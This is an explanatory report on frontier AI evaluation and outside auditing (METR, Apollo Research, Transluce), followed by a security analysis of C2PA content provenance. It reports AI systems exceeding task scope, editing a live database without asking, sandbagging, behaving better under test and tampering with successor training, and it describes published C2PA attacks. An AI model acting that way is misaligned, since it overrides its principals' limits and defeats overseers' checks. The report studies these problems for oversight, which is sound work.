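On SWE-Bench Pro, the score rose 0.3 points when the token budget less than doubled, which is weak evidence of what a tenfold increase would do. The gain on HealthBench was also only 0.3 points, but the budget there rose more than 600-fold, which is good evidence that extra tokens alone don't help. The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

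Even when a model's performance curve is flat, a different way of testing can raise its score. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers and counted the best, success on HealthBench rose by 14 points, with the pass mark set at the median score. Some of that gain would disappear in ordinary use, where nobody picks out the best answer. But an attacker often can, because trying an exploit shows whether it works.

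These results support the view in *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, that a capability claim without its elicitation details is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, so that readers can tell whether a model failed because it is weak or because the test stopped too soon.

### Whether upper bounds are possible

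Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do, mainly because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the best possible performance. They add that a model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might pick up what it lacks from instructions and examples while working on it. Similarly, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of outputs cannot verify some of the claims that governance rules now call for, including the claim that a model's catastrophic capability is bounded.

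Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation in almost the opposite way, as one that produces a numerical upper bound on how badly particular models will score on a measure of risk in a particular deployment setting. Limiting the bound to a particular deployment setting narrows the disagreement considerably. A bound on what Wren could ever do is much harder to defend than a bound on what Larkfield's customers could get from it this year through a monitored service.

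Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this in principle. For misuse by people, they write, evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at finding and drawing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators might manage that if they can retrain the model or use a version without safety training while attackers cannot. They lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall well short of this standard.

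They see no comparable standard for a model that causes harm by acting on its own. Such a model might use abilities that human evaluators had failed to draw out, and it might deliberately do badly on the test.

People who defend using bounds on capability for practical decisions rely on a safety margin. In guidance on safety cases, AISI says that "the system is incapable of serious harm" is a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but AISI becomes less confident in it as test results approach the threshold for danger. *Safety Cases* likewise requires a large margin, to allow for later improvements in scaffolding.

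The token measurements give one way to judge whether a margin is large. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubles. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, that model would reach 50 percent at around 650 million tokens. Scaling up from the $10 average, each run would cost roughly $130. If a developer's danger threshold were 50 percent, most criminals could afford to cross the margin.

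This kind of extrapolation covers gradual improvement from larger budgets, but it would not have predicted the jump from 5 to 71 percent that Naptime's scaffolding produced. A margin therefore has to allow for new techniques as well as larger budgets, and there is no agreed way to calculate how much to add.

Kaur suggests a partial check on elicitation, a *positive control*, which is a reference model known to have the capability. Evaluators run the same procedure on it to measure how often the procedure detects the capability. If a procedure detects the capability in 90 percent of capable models and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of the others, one negative result divides the odds that a model is capable by nine. If the false alarm rate is 85 percent instead, a negative result reduces those odds by only a third. Kaur writes that developers often build such reference models but almost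 never report the detection rate. The check is less informative about a new model that hides its abilities in a way the reference model does not.

The case for probabilistic bounds is the stronger one when the concern is misuse of a model that is far below the danger threshold and has secure weights. It weakens as models improve. For attacks on company networks, it largely no longer applies to the leading models, since GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run.

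### Making developers justify their assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulation require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For an existing model, these would include that the threat model covers every relevant route to harm, that the proxy tasks are valid and that elicitation was adequate. Claims about future models need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear before a dangerous ability does, and early enough for testers to catch them. Outside experts would review the justifications, and developers would publish them where safe.

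Regulators could order the company to stop development if the reasons were inadequate or the evaluations showed unacceptable danger. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart would let development continue only if the assumptions very probably hold. That standard is also probabilistic, so they and their opponents disagree mainly about how much doubt is acceptable and who has to remove it.

Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that it is unclear how anyone could justify assuming full elicitation for autonomous systems, and that nobody can robustly show that warning signs will come early enough. A regulator who agreed and applied the rule strictly would have to halt the development of high-risk models now, whatever their test scores. That makes sense to someone who thinks the possible harm is catastrophic and the harm from delay is small by comparison. Someone who thinks delay does more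 harm, or who trusts other protections to catch what tests miss, would accept a weaker justification.

The disclosure part of the proposal does not depend on settling this, and companies have already adopted some of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' safety policies partly on whether they show that their elicitation matches what attackers could do. One policy earned 75 percent. It lists techniques such as further training and setups with several models working together, and calls for elicitation to reflect the resources available to the attackers in each threat model. It lost marks because it does not specify those resources or how much computation the company spends on the further training. Without this information, an outside reviewer cannot check whether the testers tried as hard as an attacker would.

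## Whether test behaviour and outside review predict behaviour in use

Even if Larkfield's testers had disclosed every detail of their elicitation, they might still not have foreseen the payroll incident. It happened because Wren edited the live database without asking when the practice copy failed to load. Nobody had doubted that it was able to do this. A model's *capabilities* are the things it can do, and its *propensities* are the things it tends to do. A claim about a propensity is therefore a claim about how often the model does something in a given kind of situation when it could have done otherwise.

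Alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, already affect releases. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 after it fell short in such tests.

### Why tendencies are harder to measure than abilities

Testers can establish that a model has a capability from a single success, and better elicitation brings them closer to the model's real limit. But if the model misbehaves once in a test, they learn only that it sometimes acts that way, and better elicitation may not help at all in predicting its behaviour in use. A tester who rewrites the prompt until the model misbehaves has learned what people can make it do, which is closer to a finding about capability.

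Propensities also vary with the situation. Suppose Wren works around obstacles without permission in 0.1 percent of tasks where all its tools function, and in 20 percent of tasks where one has failed. If 1 percent of Larkfield's test tasks include a failed tool, the testers will measure an overall rate of about 0.3 percent. If tools fail in 10 percent of customers' tasks, the rate in use will be about 2.1 percent, seven times as high, with no change to the model. In general, the overall rate is Σ w<sub>s</sub>r<sub>s</sub>, where r<sub>s</sub> is the rate of the behaviour in situation s and w<sub>s</sub> is the share of tasks in which that situation arises. Testers control these shares only in their own tests, and running more tests with the same mix would make the 0.3 percent estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the rate in use.

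Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise at the AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate in that setup is probably between 11 and 35 percent. But the institute had asked for hacking, had deliberately switched on internet access and was running the model without its cyber safeguards. Few customers' requests combine those conditions. The result therefore shows that the model does not always stay within the scope of its task, but it is poor evidence of how often the model exceeds that scope in ordinary work.

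Counting rare behaviour is hard even for a company with full records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had got into real systems during hacking tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (logs of what a model did) in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases. That scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

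Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is less reassuring than it looks, because an automated first pass found signs of internet access in only about 2 percent of the larger set. In most of the rest, the model probably had no opportunity to misbehave in this way. The four cases also do not establish that Claude would knowingly attack a real company, because the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access and a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

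Behaviour too rare for testers to catch still matters because of the scale of use. If a model does something harmful in one task in a million, it would do so about five times a day in a service that handles five million tasks daily.

Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they would in use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, gave this as its main disagreement with Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

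### What an outside evaluator's word depends on

Larkfield would probably call Wren safe whether or not it was, so its statement is only weak evidence of safety. An outside evaluator's agreement can be stronger evidence, depending on how much access the evaluator has to the model and to internal records, how free it is to choose the questions and publish its findings, and whether it relies on Larkfield for money.

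Evaluators with access only to the finished model miss a lot. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or undermine their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment, long before release. A misaligned model, which pursues aims its developer did not intend, might tamper with the training of its successor. Other risks depend on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use and what staff do when it raises an alarm. Evaluators can examine these only with access to records and staff.

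An evaluator who may check only the company's own claims can find mistakes in them, but will struggle to find what the company left out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to define their own measures and criteria. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

A favourable review is weaker evidence of safety when the company can choose which reviews to publish. Suppose a reviewer objects to nine in ten unsafe models and one in ten safe ones. A favourable review then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the company can commission three independent reviews without disclosing them all and publish only a favourable one, it will have something to publish for 99.9 percent of safe models and 27 percent of unsafe ones. The published review then multiplies the odds by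 less than four, and readers cannot tell whether it was the only one commissioned.

An unpaid reviewer avoids the most familiar source of pressure, money, but can still depend on the developer for information and access. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement before the model's release. It relied mainly on background knowledge and on Anthropic, which supplied most of the facts, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR had ten business days of access for its own tests. Anthropic could then review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

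### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues from four claims that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is unlikely. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. The expected harm from known misalignment is low. Unknown severe misalignment that affects the model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". If some misalignment exists anyway, safeguards will probably prevent the worst outcomes.

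Anthropic bases its judgement of "very unlikely" on four weaker claims, two using the word "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". They concern its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of these models, and tests of their behaviour. Several weaker claims can together support a stronger one, but only if no single mistake would undermine them all. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated this risk "low" overall, up from "very low" in its previous report.

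On 20 October, METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

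The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also drawn on other internal material, written answers and staff interviews. A reviewer with only one document can judge whether its conclusion follows from its evidence, but can do little to check whether that evidence is accurate or complete. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

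A conclusion can be correct even if most of the argument for it is weak. Suppose a catastrophe requires that Wren be capable of causing one, that it be misaligned, and that the safeguards fail. Larkfield estimates the chances at 1 in 50, 1 in 50 and 1 in 10, each assuming the earlier conditions hold, so the overall chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 25,000. A reviewer accepts the capability figure but thinks the evidence supports nothing lower than 1 in 5 for misalignment and 1 in 2 for the safeguards failing, which gives an overall chance of 1 in 500. If both count anything below 1 in 100 as low, they agree that the risk from Wren is low.

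Then Larkfield trains a successor that is certainly capable enough. The risk is now 1 in 500 by Larkfield's figures, which is still low, but 1 in 10 by the reviewer's. METR's agreement with Anthropic is similar in form. It supports the conclusion that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk, but gives little reason to expect more capable models to be low-risk too.

METR also doubts the methods, which is a separate problem. Like a capability test that misses most capable models, an assessment that would rate most high-risk models "low" provides little evidence that a model is low-risk. Anyone who believes such a rating does so mostly because they already thought low risk was likely.

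The conclusion depends mostly on the capability argument, which claims an upper bound on what the model can do. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound from the tasks alone. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the results fitting the trend from earlier models and partly on further information from Anthropic. That is a reasonable basis for a best guess, but it depends on the trend continuing and on Anthropic's information being accurate.

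Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers with only the public version could not have known whether the missing examples made the monitoring look better or worse. The clearest benefit of outside access in this case is that METR could tell them the public evidence was too favourable.

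METR had much deeper access for two studies it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI systems that do AI research, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It also thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

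Deeper access can make a review better informed but harder for anyone else to check. METR had seen one document in October and could publish its review without redactions, but in November, when it had seen far more, it could show readers less of the basis for its conclusions. It could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's reading of it.

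### The arrangements of late 2026

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it will give evaluators deeper access and let them report their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

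In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the research nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The pilots are narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will examine whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

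Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of an outside review in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected alignment tests and a large number of transcripts. They can also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

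Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but it may not publish results about internal-only models. This is a significant gap because outsiders have no other way to observe how those models behave. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
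| METR at Anthropic, from October | Employee-like access for six staff | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Public reports; Apollo Research may explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

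Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. He adds that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary pledges that AI companies signed in September.

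The accord now has a deadline, with Reuters reporting on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They will choose those auditors before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. Hiring an auditor also settles little about what the auditor may see or publish, so companies could meet the deadline with terms as different as those in the table.

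Brundage and colleagues had proposed something more demanding in January, which they call frontier AI auditing. Third parties with deep access to non-public information would rigorously verify developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including internal deployment, information security and how managers make safety decisions.

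Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Level 1 was the best practice at the time, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even in a very good audit today, auditors have to take some of what the company says on trust.

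METR's work inside Anthropic appears closest to level 2. Transluce's pilot has deep access for its purpose but covers only one part of OpenAI's testing, so it cannot support a conclusion about the whole company. METR's October review was further from the proposal than either because it relied on the company's own account.

The proposal also requires audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. METR's October review shows why. It covered the risk as of July, and by the time it appeared, METR had assessed a newer model, Mythos 5.1. An argument that depends on a model's limited capabilities should lapse as soon as a company starts using a substantially more capable one.

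### Dependence on the companies

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

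Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The daily work is similar, but a bank cannot withdraw its supervisor's authority, as a developer can with an embedded evaluator. By the standard of Bommasani and colleagues, an embedded evaluator is not fully a third party, even if unpaid, because it has a contract with the developer.

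METR's record is some evidence against the strongest version of this objection. It published the words "far from adequate" while Anthropic still had a veto. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risks of automated research, and expected the company to revise the public text. Giving METR access also helped before METR reported anything, because Anthropic was assembling material to share with METR when it found the transcripts its first search had missed, which revealed the fourth incident.

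METR also works with several developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could continue its work without any one company's cooperation, but it still needs the industry's goodwill.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. METR's reviews in October and November criticised the reasoning or the warning threshold, but both accepted that the risk was low, and a company can easily tolerate that kind of criticism. A finding of high risk just before an important release would be a much harder test of the arrangement, and outsiders cannot say how Anthropic or OpenAI would respond to one.

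Brundage and colleagues propose to reduce auditors' dependence on the companies they audit through disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and new ways of paying for audits. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The proposal goes further by adding an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for going easy on a company. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits, but the measures would constrain those organisations too. To stop a company from shutting out an auditor who had been hard on it, governments, insurers or large customers would have to make the audit a condition of something the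 company needs. Brundage and colleagues do propose making audits a requirement in public procurement.

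## What a signed provenance record establishes

An outside evaluator can spend weeks inside a company before judging its models, but a newspaper editor who wants to print a picture of a flooded street has only the file and perhaps an hour. If the file carries a signed provenance record, she can check the record without asking anyone's permission.

The main open standard for such records, known publicly as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in 2021. C2PA says that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard by February 2026.

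### One photograph, from the camera to the newspaper

Suppose the street really did flood, and a freelance photographer took a picture of it with a camera that supports the standard. Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026) describes what happens next.

When a photographer presses the shutter, the camera writes a set of *assertions*, statements about the file such as the camera model, the time and the location. It also computes a *hash*, a short string of characters derived from the file's bytes. Changing one pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The specification calls this hash a *hard binding* because it ties the record to one file.

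The camera then lists the assertions in a *claim* and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that private key, but cannot use the public key to make such a signature. The assertions, claim and signature together form a *manifest*, which the camera embeds in the image file.

A public key does not identify its holder, so the manifest includes a *certificate*, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for who holds the key. Websites use the same type of certificate to prove their identity to browsers. C2PA keeps a *trust list* of the authorities whose certificates it accepts. Since 2024 the list has been meant for hardware and software, so the certificate in this case identifies the make of camera, not the photographer. The camera can also send a hash to a *time-stamp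 authority*, an independent server that signs the hash together with the current time.

The photographer later crops and brightens the picture, which changes its hash, so the camera's manifest no longer matches it. Her editing program writes a new manifest with the new hash and a list of the edits, signs it with its own key, and includes the camera's manifest as an *ingredient*. She can redact the location from the camera's manifest, but the program must record the redaction, and the standard prohibits removing the list of edits or the hash.

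The editor opens the file in a *validator*, a program that checks manifests. The validator recomputes the file's hash, compares it with the signed one, checks the signature, and checks whether the certificate traces back to the trust list. A manifest can pass every check except the last, because anybody can issue a certificate to themselves. In that case the record is intact, but no authority on the list vouches for the signer.

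### What a valid record proves

If all the checks succeed, and the validator and the cryptography work properly, the editor knows that somebody who controlled a particular private key made certain statements about this file, and that the hashed parts of the file have not changed since. For example, nobody between the photographer and the newspaper has added a floating car to the picture, unless they also signed the result with their own key.

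The record does not prove that its statements are true, that the scene was real or that the signer is honest. Neither the certificate authority nor the coalition looks at the photograph. A camera with a wrong clock will sign the wrong time, and a camera would sign a picture of a film set, or of a screen showing one of Wren's videos, just as it would sign a picture of a real event.

C2PA's answers to common criticisms (2025) explain that checking a record establishes whether its provenance information is intact and comes from a trusted signer, not whether it is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, one of C2PA's founders, likewise says that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. A valid record can also be incomplete, because checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded (*Trustworthy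 synthetic visual media*, 2026).

A signature supports some statements better than others. If Larkfield's servers sign a statement that Wren made a video, the company has little reason to lie, and the key sits on machines it controls. A signed statement that a camera took a picture is weaker evidence, because forgers have a strong motive to fake it and can buy a camera with the key inside.

An accurate provenance record can still mislead. Someone trying to discredit a genuine photograph of a flood could use an AI tool to alter one corner of the sky, and the new manifest would correctly list an AI edit. Young and colleagues call deceptions of this kind "reversal" attacks, because they make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. They recommend that validators show where in the picture each edit occurred, which would let a viewer see that the floodwater is untouched.

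### The 2026 security analysis

Everything so far assumes that the C2PA standard works as intended. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues concluded that it does not in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (April 2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They used formal methods, building a mathematical model of the protocol to work out what an attacker could do within its rules. They also tested validators and examined the conformance programme through which C2PA certifies products.

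They found two security goals in the specifications and added three that they consider essential for any such system.

| Security goal | Whose goal | Main weakness found |
|---|---|---|
| Validators detect tampering with the record | C2PA's | Validators need not check whether a certificate has been revoked |
| Validators detect changes to the hashed parts of the file | C2PA's | The same |
| Validators detect changes to any part of the file | The researchers' | The standard allows unhashed parts |
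| Camera and validator agree on the time stamp | The researchers' | An attacker can replace the time stamp |
| Certified validators agree with each other | The researchers' | Some give contradictory results |

The problem with revocation is the most serious, and Golaszewski and colleagues say it defeats all five goals. A manufacturer revokes a certificate when it learns that someone has stolen or misused the key. After a Nikon Z6 III camera signed an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, one certified validator still showed the image's signature as valid and another showed it as invalid, but neither displayed the revocation. Someone may therefore have signed an image with a stolen key, and the editor's software may not warn her even when the manufacturer knows.

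The unhashed parts, called *exclusion ranges*, exist partly so that people can later remove private details, such as a location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put the location in an exclusion range. When the researchers changed the location, a certified validator displayed the false one without warning. This result breaks only a goal the researchers added, since C2PA's guarantee covers only changes to the hashed parts. But an editor who sees a location beside a valid signature will probably assume the signature covers it.

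Time stamps are weak because nothing in the signed data refers to them, so an attacker can remove one and attach another. Because an honest authority stamps only the current time, the replacement makes the file look newer. Someone could use this to present footage of last year's flood as this morning's.

Genuine files can also fail validation. An unaltered image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later because its certificate had expired. Expiry matters for election records because US federal law requires officials to keep them for 22 months.

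Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. They do call the underlying cryptography "battle tested", and nobody in their study forged a signature without a key. The editor can still use a valid record as a lead, but she should confirm the time and place with the photographer before she prints them.

As of late August 2026, C2PA's news page listed no reply to the study. C2PA had answered earlier critics in 2025, arguing that the same kind of certificate has protected websites and PDF documents for decades, and that software can later add a time stamp or proof of a certificate's status to a manifest. Those answers defend the individual components, whereas the 2026 study mainly criticises how the specifications combine them and which checks they leave optional.

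The researchers report that version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Version 2.3 lets software declare which version of the standard it followed. The lack of that information was one cause of the contradictory results. But the declaration is optional, and version 2.3 also extended the use of exclusion ranges.

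Two demonstrations since then suggest that the problems can be exploited in practice. Buchanan published an AI-generated image that validators accept as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance programme currently defines (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, 2026). The weakness was in the phone, since someone who takes full control of it can make it sign a file that never came from the image sensor. In October, Buchanan used exclusion ranges to produce a picture of winning lottery numbers with a time stamp from hours before the draw (*How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, 2026).

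Young and colleagues had already concluded that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance and that manufacturers need to protect keys in secure hardware. Buchanan's first result shows that even a top-rated product may not protect its signing process well enough.

A valid camera record is weaker evidence that a picture is genuine when more fakes also have one. Suppose half of genuine news photographs have a valid record and only one fake in 1,000 does. A valid record then multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 500. If it becomes easy to get valid records for fakes and one fake in five has one, a record multiplies those odds by only 2.5.

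### What a missing record means

Most pictures that reach the editor have no provenance record. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, runs Metawatch, a service that checks images from websites, mainly those of news organisations. In July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* showed C2PA manifests on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 percent. The share was 0.09 percent in May, but a few sites can sharply change counts this small, and four of the 15 images were on IPTC's own.

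OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva, a design service, two. None had a camera maker as its latest signer. Thirteen were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its hash. IPTC notes that such a mismatch typically happens when a website's delivery system re-encodes an image, so a mismatch is not good evidence of deception either.

Bayes' theorem gives the weight of a missing record. Let *a* be the share of genuine images that reach the viewer with a record, and assume that fakes never have one. A fake then lacks a record with probability 1, and a genuine image lacks one with probability 1 − *a*, so a missing record multiplies the odds that an image is fake by 1/(1 − *a*). Starting from even odds, the chance that it is fake becomes

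1 / (1 + (1 − *a*)) = 1 / (2 − *a*).

With *a* at 0.22 percent, this is about 50.1 percent, so the editor has learned almost nothing. If nine in ten genuine images had a record, it would be about 91 percent.

The last column of the table uses a lower base rate, with only one image in 100 being fake.

| Genuine images that arrive with a record | Chance of fake if record is missing, starting from 50% | Chance of fake if record is missing, starting from 1% |
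|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 50.1% | 1.0% |
| 18% | 54.9% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

Suppose 90 percent of genuine images carry signed provenance records, and 1 percent of the images uploaded to a platform are fakes without records. If the platform treated every unsigned image as fake, about ten of every 11 images it flagged would be genuine.

Metawatch's figure probably overstates *a* for photographs, because it includes every image with a manifest, even those OpenAI signed. The assumption that fakes never have a record is also too strong, as the Nikon and Pixel images show. Both corrections make a missing record weaker evidence of a fake.

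The calculation depends on how many records survive until someone looks at the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them, and it calls a manifest evidence when present and "silent when absent". Goedecke's example is a signed image that loses its manifest when someone sends it as a Facebook message and downloads it again. If 90 percent of genuine photographs started with a record but platforms stripped four out of five, only 18 percent would still have one on arrival (the second row of the table). More cameras that sign photographs would help little unless platforms also changed how they handle files. Goedecke notes that keeping the manifests would cost platforms money, since each adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes.

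Meta and TikTok sit on C2PA's steering committee, so the coalition has some influence over this problem. It also offers a technical remedy, *Durable Content Credentials*, in which the signer stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository. Software can find that copy through a watermark in the image or a fingerprint, a set of measurable features that near-copies of an image share. A fingerprint can match the wrong image, so C2PA recommends that a person review any manifest found that way.

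Someone who wants to deceive can delete the record. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that a checker can deter this only by treating a missing record as suspicious, which makes sense only if nearly all content, genuine and synthetic, is signed. In *Content Credentials* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British partners advise against automatic suspicion, since people may withhold provenance information for legitimate reasons such as privacy. Too little content is currently signed for a missing record to be suspicious in itself.

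A missing record can be informative when a particular source signs consistently, even if others haven't adopted the standard. If a government ministry signs 99 percent of its videos, and the signatures survive on the channel where the editor looks, fakes in the minister's name are 100 times as likely to be unsigned as genuine releases. The agencies recommend consistent signing for roughly this reason.

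### The privacy cost of identifying signers

A record that reveals more about who took a picture is more useful to an editor but can also put the photographer in more danger. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 review, found that manifests can include precise locations and details about the creator. C2PA intends these details to be optional and allows people to redact some of them, but the review warns that products could override those protections. C2PA's own harms analysis, quoted in the review, acknowledges that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases and that governments could misuse the system.

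C2PA removed named people from its core specification in 2024. A separate specification, *Identity Assertion*, lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and attach it to a file. This makes anonymity possible but does not guarantee it. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports transparency rules for AI. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled editing software because her distributors require it. She gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. She then films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it to reporters anonymously. The provenance data could reveal who she is, even though she has not used AI.

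Privacy also explains some of the security weaknesses. Exclusion ranges leave parts of a file unprotected so that people can remove a location, and C2PA made revocation checks optional because an online check reveals to the certificate authority which certificate someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues think the standard could provide both privacy and security. They propose using additional signatures to allow redaction, instead of leaving parts of the file unprotected. For revocation, a validator could download a complete list of revoked certificates and search it privately, but the specifications forbid such lists.

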